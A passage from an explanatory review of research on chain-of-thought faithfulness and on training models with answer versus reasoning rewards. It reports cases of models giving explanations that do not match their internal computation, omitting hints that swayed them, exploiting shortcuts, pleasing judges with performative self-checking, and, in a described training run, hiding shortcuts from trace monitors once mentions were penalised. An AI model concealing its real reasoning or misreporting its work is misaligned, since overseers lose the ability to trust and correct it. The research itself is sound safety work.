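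*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) keeps the reward the same but changes how the model learns from it. In one version, the answer tokens can't draw directly on the question during weight updates, so they have to get their information from the trace. This limits how much training can strengthen a route from question to answer that bypasses the reasoning. In arithmetic and code-repair tasks where a shortcut was available, the paper's methods made models more likely to mention the shortcut in their traces.

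### Mazes with somebody else's directions

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) went further in *Beyond Semantics* and trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. They used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid because a program can check every step of a search through a maze. They trained the transformers from scratch, so the models knew only what they had learned from the mazes.

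The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next. For each one, it adds the number of steps taken to get there and the horizontal and vertical distance left to the goal, then explores the square with the lowest total. The trace records each square as A* lists it and explores it, and the path follows. For comparison, the researchers made a second training set by shuffling the traces, so that each maze had its own correct path but the trace from a different maze.

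On mazes that branch like a tree, a model trained on paths alone found a correct path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a model also trained on correct traces and 83.3% for one also trained on shuffled traces. The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO and repeated the whole experiment on mazes with randomly scattered walls.

| Mazes and traces used in training | Correct paths before GRPO | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid traces among correct paths, before | Valid traces among correct paths, after |
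|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-like, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Tree-like, shuffled traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Scattered walls, shuffled traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled traces contained no information about the maze being solved, yet models that wrote such traces did far better than the model that wrote none. The extra tokens may have allowed the network to do more computation, or the traces may have taught it useful general facts about grids. When the researchers shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy dropped, but it recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A likely reason is that a model trained on a mixture has no way to distinguish traces that help predict the path from traces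 that don't.

The third row of the table is hard to reconcile with the theory that answer rewards favour valid reasoning. The checking program counts a trace as valid only if it reaches the goal and matches the path the model gives, so a valid trace should always earn the reward. This satisfies the main condition of Wen and colleagues' theorem. But correct paths with valid traces fell from 46% of all responses to 39%, while correct paths with invalid traces rose from 11% to 50%. Barzilai and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the condition holds. The training also included a small bonus for less predictable output, which may have introduced errors that the answer reward did not remove.

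The validity figures make the traces look worse than they were, because one illegal entry makes even a long, almost entirely correct trace invalid. And on the tree-like mazes, GRPO slightly improved validity. The experiment shows that traces can raise accuracy without meaning anything, but Valmeekam and colleagues don't claim that traces never have meaning. A model trained on millions of human explanations may use its traces differently from one trained only on mazes, although the group reports broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model.

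### A model that stopped writing its reasoning

In one case, an ordinary language model stopped writing out its reasoning during training without being instructed to. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had scored better on a particular benchmark. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

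With answer rewards, the model gained three points for a right prediction, lost three for a wrong one, and gained or lost up to one more for its format. Partway through training, it stopped writing reasoning. It still received the format reward because it wrote the right tags, with nothing useful between them. The researchers then added a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters, and the model began to repeat the same few sentences before giving its prediction.

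| Training | Reasoning by the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary trace | 25.3% |
| Labels only | none, by design | 77.1% |
| Answer rewards | none | 72.7% |
| A few written explanations, then answer rewards | coherent | 71.4% |
| The same, with another variant of GRPO | short and superficial | 71.4% |

The last model sometimes justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. The four trained models' accuracies are within six points of one another, although their traces range from coherent arguments to nothing. The models could use whatever they had learned about promising research without writing it down.

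Forecasting of this kind may suit a model that answers directly because, unlike a mathematics problem, it involves no derivation that the model would skip. Nobody can deduce from two descriptions which method will win, and an experienced researcher would also rely partly on a feel for what tends to work.

### When the work happens inside the network

A model may have a good reason for its answer even if the answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning, because the network could have worked out the answer before writing anything. The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 computed all its answers this way.

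In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found something similar in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how groups of internal features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept, affect one another and the output. When the model has to add 36 and 59 and answer immediately, one route through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The two results together give 95.

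When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that it had done this. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

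The model therefore used a sound computation but explained it incorrectly. The same "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was active in many other settings. In one, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Journals number their volumes by year, so the model could get 1995 by adding 36 to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. The model does well here by the standard of having a general procedure.

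Models can also carry out longer chains of reasoning internally. To complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first activated features for Texas and then those for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed, so the model used both a reason and a shortcut. When two processes support the same answer, removing one may not change it.

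Inspecting a model's internal computation can also show that its written reasoning is made up. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64, in which the model did compute the intermediate step it wrote down. On a harder problem, which needed the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

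These methods gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied a simplified copy of the network before testing their conclusions on the original. Their examples show that a model can reason soundly without writing the reasoning down, but not how often this happens.

Results on Yu and colleagues' eight low-scoring tasks give some reason to think that the work the model did inside the network was poor. Accuracy rose from about 30% to as much as 63% when the model learned to write out the steps. Learning this should have added little if the model had already been rotating grids and counting bits by a complete method inside the network.

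### Whether models mention a hint

A trace can also influence the answer and still omit something else that influenced it. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model changes its answer to B, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

The best-known test of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Training on answer rewards raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An answer reward is the same whether or not a model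 discloses a hint, so it does not encourage disclosure.

Young repeated the test with 12 newer or more varied open models, all trained partly with reinforcement learning. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted its rate better than its size did. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always lead to low disclosure. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

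Jia and colleagues explain how disclosure differs from dependence. They call a trace necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if, once the trace is known, the question provides no further information about the answer. In symbols, a complete trace has

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

where P is the prompt, C the trace and A the answer, and I measures how much P reveals about A when C is already known. An undisclosed hint makes a trace incomplete, however much the model relied on the rest of it.

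In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the model that disclosed hints more often seemed to depend less on its written reasoning. Among questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. But when the researchers hid the trace from the part of the computation that produces the answer, Qwen3-8B's answers changed less than the other model's. The researchers regard this as a fault in that way of measuring whether the trace is necessary. They prefer a measure based on how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token, which ranked the models as they had expected.

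Researchers also disagree about how strongly a trace's failure to mention a hint counts against its faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a colleague tells a mathematician that the answer is probably B. She looks for an argument for B, finds a good one, and would now believe B even if the colleague withdrew the remark. Her written solution needn't mention the remark. On McCain's account of basing, her belief is based on the argument, because the argument would be enough to sustain it. This defence doesn't work when the hint points to a wrong answer, since no sound argument supports that answer.

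### The dispute over what traces are for

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group behind the maze experiments, thinks that people should stop reading traces as reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, propose that a trace is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. It is useful if

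P(correct answer | question + trace) > P(correct answer | question)

and nothing in this condition requires the trace to make sense to a person. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a model is doing "approximate retrieval" from its training data, something between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to the first. He compares the trace to words that people mumble to jog their memory. The words may help even if they don't describe how the memory came back.

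Several findings besides the mazes fit this view. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, a model could use strings of dots in place of a written trace. DeepSeek found that its model became less accurate after being trained to keep its traces in readable English. Kambhampati and colleagues report a study in which people who saw a trace, or a summary of one, were more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right. They recommend checking the solution and ignoring how convincing the trace sounds.

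Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, dismisses such criticism. He told Quanta that the reasoning models Apple tested earlier broke down on certain puzzles because of a quirk in their training, that those models are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He thinks the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, reasoned as a human would.

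Bubeck's reply was about Apple's puzzles and doesn't account for the maze results. A better model might succeed where Apple's failed, but the models trained on shuffled traces already succeeded, and it's unclear why. His point about the models' age and size is still a fair objection to most of the experiments on dependence. Yu and colleagues' main results come from a model with three billion parameters, and even moving to seven billion changed some of them.

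Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a position between the two. She accepts that writing traces makes models more accurate, but thinks the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. She also thinks much of the text isn't useful and can be removed. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley supports this last point. Between 30% and 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer, and removing half the steps barely lowered accuracy. Mitchell still thinks the reasons behind an answer matter, because people need to know when they can trust a model, including on questions where nobody can easily check the result.

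The evidence fits Mitchell's position best. Kambhampati is right that a trace can help without meaning what it appears to mean. But Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof implies that a transformer has to write down intermediate results to follow a long enough chain of dependent steps, and Yu and colleagues' models scored 18 points lower without a trace on the tasks where the trace was informative. In those cases the content of the trace evidently affects the model's answer. Kambhampati could accept this and still deny that a person reading the trace can rely on it, which is the claim he cares about most.

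Outside researchers can't settle the question for the strongest models, because they would need to cut short or swap the raw reasoning traces, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish them. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Only the companies can test whether Bubeck is right about newer models.

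## Training runs that reward answers compared with runs that reward reasoning

If a model can earn a reward for a correct answer even when its reasoning is invalid, rewarding the reasoning itself might produce more valid reasoning. Several groups have tested this by training the same model once with each type of reward, keeping everything else as similar as possible. People or judge models then check whether the reasoning traces that accompany correct answers are valid. This doesn't show whether the model used those traces to reach its answers.

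### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. One copy learned to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. Another was given five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR. A third did both, starting with the human solutions. Each model attempted every test question 96 times and gave its most common answer. People then checked 200 of each model's correct answers for wrong steps.

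| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |

The first two models got almost the same number of questions wrong, but the one trained on right answers had a wrong step in nearly twice as many of its right answers. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two models' ranges overlap heavily. The lower end of each range includes only solutions in which both readers found a mistake, and the upper end includes those in which either did.

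Some of the mistakes were also in the wording. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model trained on right answers correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but in between it wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", which the readers counted as an error.

The models trained on human solutions also had much more to learn from, with hundreds of tokens per question compared with between one and four for a final answer. A model that imitates these solutions learns how a tidy solution reads as well as which steps are correct, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. On pre-algebra problems from another dataset, all the models got between 60% and 70% of answers wrong, and the kind of training made no noticeable difference.

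### A reward model that learned to check steps

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score a solution after every step. For one model, they labelled every step "correct" if the solution's final answer was right and "incorrect" if it wasn't. They trained the other on labels from people, who had marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

The reward model trained on answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with answer labels like those it had learned from only 77% of the time. Suppose a solution to the cookie problem correctly works out that there are 96 cookies and then goes wrong. The answer label for that first step is "incorrect", but the step contains no sign of the later mistake. The model can only guess whether a solution that has gone well so far will succeed, and usually it will. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising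 a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer and comparing. This resembles Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theoretical result, in which a learner recovers the reward for each step from the total for each sequence of steps.

The researchers then used this reward model to train the solver that had seen only five worked examples. The table compares the result with the same solver trained directly on right answers. In both cases, a reward model also helped choose the final solution from the 96 attempts.

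| What the solver learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on right answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Both solvers had the same outside information, so the improvement came from using known answers to grade reasoning. Solvers that began with human solutions did slightly better still. Wrong steps appeared in 3.4% of their right answers when the reward model had learned from answers and in 3.8% when it had learned from steps, so having people label steps brought no visible benefit here.

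Uesato and colleagues warn that reward models trained on answers may learn to recognise sound steps only in mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right number. On CommonsenseQA, where guesses often succeed, training on answers would do much less to teach a reward model what a sound step looks like.

Step labels did better a year later on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) paid people to label 800,000 steps in solutions by a version of GPT-4, then trained a reward model on the labels. Given 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose one with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on answers. The same model wrote the solutions in both cases, and the researchers deliberately didn't train it with either reward model. The experiment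 therefore shows that step labels help to select among solutions, but not that they teach a model to reason better. It also scored only the final answers of the chosen solutions.

### Six kinds of false positive

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, repeated the comparison with newer methods. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on about 9,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then read its four solutions to each of 170 test problems and sorted the right answers with flawed reasoning into six kinds.

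| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 (it turns out to be 2) | 34 |
| Coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
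| Unproved assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| An error that doesn't matter | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The most common kind of flawed solution is less serious than simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. Adding a line of text would fix most solutions of the common kind, but cancelling matching digits would give the wrong answer for almost every other fraction.

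One coincidence involves a point on a grid. Each round reflects the point in the x-axis, moves it two units up, and then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. A round turns (x, y) into (−x, 2 − y), so a second round undoes the first. Six rounds therefore return the point to its starting position, which must be (−7, −1).

The model worked backwards but counted each movement as a whole round, so after undoing six movements, which make up two rounds, it counted six rounds. Two rounds return a point to its starting place, as six do, so the answer was still right. Without the first reflection, each round would have left the point two units higher, and the same mistake would have given a wrong answer.

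Some solutions contain a "miracle step", a jump to the correct answer that the preceding work doesn't support. In an AIME problem about a town's 900 residents, for example, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line wrote the correct answer, x = 73.

### Whether the model already knew the answer

A model that writes 73 after calculating −827 presumably didn't get 73 from its calculation. To test whether the model could produce the correct answer without reasoning, Mang and colleagues had it answer each problem directly and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other false positives.

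By comparison, 64 random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem about 6% of the time. The problems were also too hard to solve at a glance, since even with reasoning the model got fewer than a fifth of the competition problems right in a single attempt. Mang and colleagues think the model had seen many of the questions and answers in its pre-training text, which would let it recall an answer without being able to reconstruct the solution.

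The probe shows that the model could produce the right answer, but not that it used that answer. A model with the right answer among 64 candidates still has to select it, and its flawed working might have helped it do so. The model could also produce the right answer in 63% of the other false positives, where no miracle occurred. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as a correlation. If they are right about the link, Wen and colleagues' theorem no longer implies that training favours valid reasoning under these conditions.

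Stronger models still made these mistakes in 2025, but made fewer of them. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that their small model had sometimes answered correctly but never with valid reasoning, and gave each problem once to four leading models of the time.

| Model | Right answers | Flawed right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
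| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

In one geometry problem about four points on a line, all the models overlooked that the points could come in a different order. The rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary problems, because the researchers chose questions known to be easy to answer correctly with bad reasoning. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions so brief that it was sometimes hard to tell whether the reasoning had a gap or the model had just not written out a step.

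### Training on a marking scheme

To reward the reasoning, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. A rubric might give points for confirming that a divisor isn't zero, or for explaining how one result leads to the next, and it had to accept any valid method. Gemini then used the rubrics to mark a large set of solutions, and a small model learned to predict those marks, much as DeepSeek's grader had learned to predict experts' marks.

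The solver's reward was now the small model's mark divided by ten, instead of a 1 or 0 for its answer. The base model, the problems and the other training settings stayed the same. The table shows the results on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts at each.

| What earned the reward | Problems with a right answer | Problems with a right answer and valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
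| The right answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Marks for the reasoning | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Rewarding the reasoning helped the model produce more right answers and more valid solutions. Of the problems it answered correctly at least once, the share with at least one valid solution rose from 46% to 75%.

The kinds of mistake changed too. In a larger sample of solutions to four sets of problems, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and ignored conditions from 232 to 113, but errors that don't matter rose from 67 to 118. A longer solution has more room for such errors, as the problem about the moving point shows. The model trained on marks found the formula for a round, proved that a second round undoes the first, and gave the right answer for the right reason. It then checked its work by following the point through all the rounds and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

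The main result is less certain because Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the marks for training, and judged which final solutions were valid. It might therefore have favoured solutions in the style it had helped to teach. Mang and colleagues tested this by having people label solutions from both models that reached the right answer. Gemini was stricter than the human readers, rejecting 93 of the 555 solutions they accepted, but it was about equally strict with both models.

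Those human labels, however, show a much smaller improvement:

| What earned the reward | Right answers read | Valid | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 403 | 251 | 152 (38%) |
| Marks for the reasoning | 457 | 304 | 153 (33%) |

The difference between 38% and 33% could easily be chance. Rewarding reasoning led the model to produce 53 more valid solutions but did not change the number of flawed ones. Most of these problems were easier than those on the AIME, and a model can give valid solutions to more hard problems without becoming more careful on easier ones.

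A second difficulty is that the solver whose reasoning was marked also learned indirectly from Gemini, a far stronger model, because a marking scheme for a particular problem contains a good deal of information about how to solve it. The other solver had only the answers. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of marking the reasoning from the benefit of Gemini's knowledge.

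### Grading one step at a time

A mark for the whole solution still treats all its steps alike. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this gives a step the wrong grade. They had a judge model check each step of 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B had written for training problems.

| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a right answer | 1,578 | 350 |
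| Solutions with a wrong answer | 1,622 | 1,630 |

Rewarding right answers would reinforce the 350 wrong steps in solutions that reached them, which are 18.2% of the steps in those solutions. It would also discourage the 1,622 correct steps in failed solutions, almost exactly half of the steps there. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers (194) contained at least one wrong step.

The same table helps to explain why answer rewards work. A correct step had a 49% chance of belonging to a solution with a right answer, compared with 18% for a wrong step. Answer rewards are therefore unreliable for judging a single step, but over many solutions they favour correct steps, as Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts for whole traces.

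To give more accurate grades, Xie and colleagues wrote marking schemes with the help of GPT-5 and had a judge model attach each mark to a particular step. Their method compares a step's marks with those for the same step in the model's other responses to the question, and adds the result to the usual advantage:

advantage of a token = advantage from the answer + advantage from its step

Suppose the scheme marks the first step of the eight responses to the cookie question, giving 0.8 for counting the cookies correctly and −1 for adding unrelated numbers, and that four of the five responses with wrong answers count correctly but make a mistake later. The average mark for the first step is then 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.78.

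| Responses | First step | From the answer | From the step | Total for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | counts correctly, right answer | +1.29 | +0.58 | +1.9 |
| 1 | adds 4 and 2, right answer | +1.29 | −1.73 | −0.4 |
| 4 | counts correctly, wrong answer | −0.77 | +0.58 | −0.2 |
| 1 | adds unrelated numbers, wrong answer | −0.77 | −1.73 | −2.5 |

Training now makes the shortcut less likely, even though it gives the right answer. Most of the undeserved penalty on the correct counting in the four failed responses is gone.

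Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% on six sets of mathematics problems after training with step-by-step marking, compared with 67.3% for a model trained on right answers with otherwise similar settings. A model trained on a single mark for each solution scored 69.0%. Xie and colleagues then checked the steps in one response to each problem of the 2025 AIME. The answer and every step were correct in 14 of 30 responses from the model trained with step-by-step marking, and in 10 of 29 from the model trained on a single mark. A difference of four problems is weak evidence, and the check didn't include the model trained on right answers, which would have been a more informative comparison.

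### Rewarding agreement between attempts

Both kinds of marking scheme relied on a stronger model, but Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, looked for signs of sound reasoning in the solver's own responses. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem from a small model trained on right answers. For 126 problems, they took the solutions with right answers and picked the one most similar to the rest and the one least similar. Readers who didn't know which was which found flawed reasoning in 22% of the most similar solutions and 35% of the least similar.

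This suggested a bonus for being typical. Son and colleagues score the similarity s of two traces by combining a measure of shared meaning with a measure of shared words. In a group of K responses, the bonus for response i is

bonus = [s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, K)] / (K − 1), leaving out s(i, i)

and only responses with right answers receive it. The bonus needs no judge, and training took about as long as with an answer reward alone.

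Readers then compared four models on 100 problems that all of them had answered correctly, again without knowing which model had written which solution.

| What earned the reward | Flawed traces |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 32% |
| Right answers, with a bonus for reasoning that fits the answer | 27% |
| Right answers, with extra weight for unusual responses | 37% |
| Right answers, with a bonus for agreement | 18% |

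This is the cleanest evidence among these studies that changing the reward can change the validity of the reasoning. Human readers judged the traces blind, every model had solved the same problems, and no stronger model had supplied information about the solutions. (The third model came from another group, which had trained it separately, so that row is less comparable.)

But the audit covered only one training run for each reward. In the audited runs, the agreement bonus raised average accuracy by 6.0 points over the plain answer reward. Across three runs the gain was 1.7 points, less than the usual difference between runs. The validity of the traces may have varied as much. A human check of larger, four-billion-parameter models also found fewer flawed traces with the bonus, which makes it less likely that the audit's result was due to chance.

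The method probably works because sound solutions to a problem tend to resemble one another, while mistakes take many forms. If most responses shared the same mistake, the bonus would favour it. If six of the eight responses to the cookie question had added 4 and 2, those six would have earned more than the two that counted the cookies. The audit couldn't reveal this weakness, because the most common line of reasoning is usually sound on problems that all four models can solve.

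### When the judge is wrong

A judge that reads the reasoning also makes mistakes. On the university-level proofs, DeepSeek-V3 passed 87.7% of those that experts accepted and 39.6% of those they rejected. To show how much such mistakes matter, the table below applies these rates to three of the earlier illustrations of Wen and colleagues' theorem. A response now earns the reward only if its answer is right and the judge approves its trace.

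| Situation | Flawed share of rewarded responses, answer check alone | With the judge as well |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 31% | 17% |
| A very hard question | 85% | 71% |
| An answer the model remembers | 81% | 66% |

Even a poor judge of reasoning helps training favour valid traces when the model remembers the answer. With the judge, a valid trace earns the reward 79% of the time and an invalid one 38%. On very hard questions, however, most rewarded responses are still flawed.

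These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are random and stay the same throughout training. But training makes whatever the judge passes more common. If the only invalid traces left were ones the judge always passed, a remembered answer with a false derivation would earn the reward 95% of the time, and training would favour invalid traces again. DeepSeek retrained the grader of its proof-writing model for a similar reason.

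Some models have already learned to please a judge in this way. When Xie and colleagues trained a model with a single mark for each solution, the average number of self-correcting phrases in its responses to the 2025 AIME rose from about one to 25. They think the scheme rewarded visible checking. Almost half of the responses went in circles, but so did 57% of the original model's by the same definition, so the rise in self-correcting phrases is better evidence. When they removed the comparison of marks between responses in another run, the model ended up putting everything into one step, and its average accuracy fell to 56.8%.

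Judges may also find the solver's mistakes convincing because they make the same ones. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, try to limit this by giving credit for a trace only if it proves useful. The model under training writes the reasoning, and a second model, which never changes, reads it and writes the answer. The reward is

reward = 0.5 × score for the answer + 0.5 × mark for the trace × improvement

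where the improvement is how much more often the second model succeeds with the trace than without it. Suppose it succeeds 30% of the time alone and 80% of the time with a trace marked 0.9. The second half of the reward is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. An elegant trace that makes no difference adds nothing, and one that does harm lowers the reward.

Han and colleagues rewarded reasoning that helped a second model reach the right answer. Compared with a reward for right answers alone, this raised average accuracy in mathematics by 4.5 points for one model and by 1.7 and 0.8 points for two others. They didn't audit the reasoning traces. A reward for useful reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is valid, and neither did Yu and colleagues' reward for causal dependence. The scoring therefore still has to exclude false reasoning that happens to lead the second model to the right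 answer.

Marking well is also expensive. When Son and colleagues trained a model with a judge that compared its responses, the run took 22 hours instead of 11 and cost an extra $43. The increases were trivial for a small model and 7,000 problems, but both grow with the number of responses. Mang and colleagues kept costs down by asking Gemini for one marking scheme per problem. They estimate that having it score every step directly would have taken about 200 requests per problem. Even with their trained marker, 17.6% of the solutions that reached the right answer and were marked ten out of ten were flawed.

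### Penalising what a model admits

A developer could also penalize reasoning traces that mention a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for shortcuts that should have applied only to the model's solutions also took account of its written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and wasn't part of any finished product.

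During training, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Monitoring only the traces might therefore have made the penalty appear to be working.

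In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty on the written reasoning therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

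Every reward for reasoning puts pressure on the trace, but the pressure differs from one reward to another, so this argument may not count against all of them. Suppose four responses to a question all have the right answer.

| Response | Answer reward | Answer reward with a penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Reward for an answer that the steps establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works the answer out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
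| Takes a shortcut and says so | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and writes nothing about it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes a shortcut and invents a derivation | 1 | 1 | 0 if the judge finds the flaw, otherwise 1 |

With the penalty, a model that takes a shortcut can recover the full reward by deleting the sentence that reveals it. If the reward instead requires the written steps to establish the answer, deleting that sentence leaves the argument incomplete, and the model has to supply the missing steps. On most mathematics problems, the easiest convincing argument may well be a valid one, so rewarding sound steps pushes the model towards real reasoning as long as the judge is hard to fool.

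The two rewards converge in the last row. A model that already knows the answer can afterwards write a derivation that no judge of the steps could fault, but that hides how the model reached the answer. If the derivation is false but persuasive, the reward for sound steps reinforces concealment, just as the penalty does. Neither reward gives any credit to a response in which the model admits its shortcut, though this is the most useful of the three shortcut responses to anyone monitoring the model. DeepSeek's reward for proofs, by contrast, gives some credit to a model that accurately describes the errors in its own proof.

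## Whether the skill carries over to changed problems

The ability to solve changed problems is the kind of understanding that matters most to someone using a model. Researchers test it by changing the rules, numbers, length or wording of problems the model can already solve. These tests don't show how a model succeeded, and a model can fail because the format is unfamiliar or it lacks some knowledge, not only because its skill is narrow.

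### Changing the rules of a game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared label supervision with answer rewards on two tasks. In one, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into a formula equal to 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With two kings, a 3 and an ace, a correct formula would be 10 + 10 + 3 + 1 in training and 13 + 13 − 3 + 1 in the test.

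In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It gave turns as compass directions ("northeast") in training and as relative directions ("slightly right") in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Further tests kept the rules the same but changed the pictures, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

Both kinds of training used the same amount of computation and started from the same copy of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model.

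| What changed in the test | Before | After label supervision | After answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the face cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Compass directions to relative ones | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Black cards to red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New York to other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The second row counts single moves, while the others count complete solutions. A score of 1.3% is worse than choosing at random among the allowed moves, so the label-trained model was presumably still giving compass directions.

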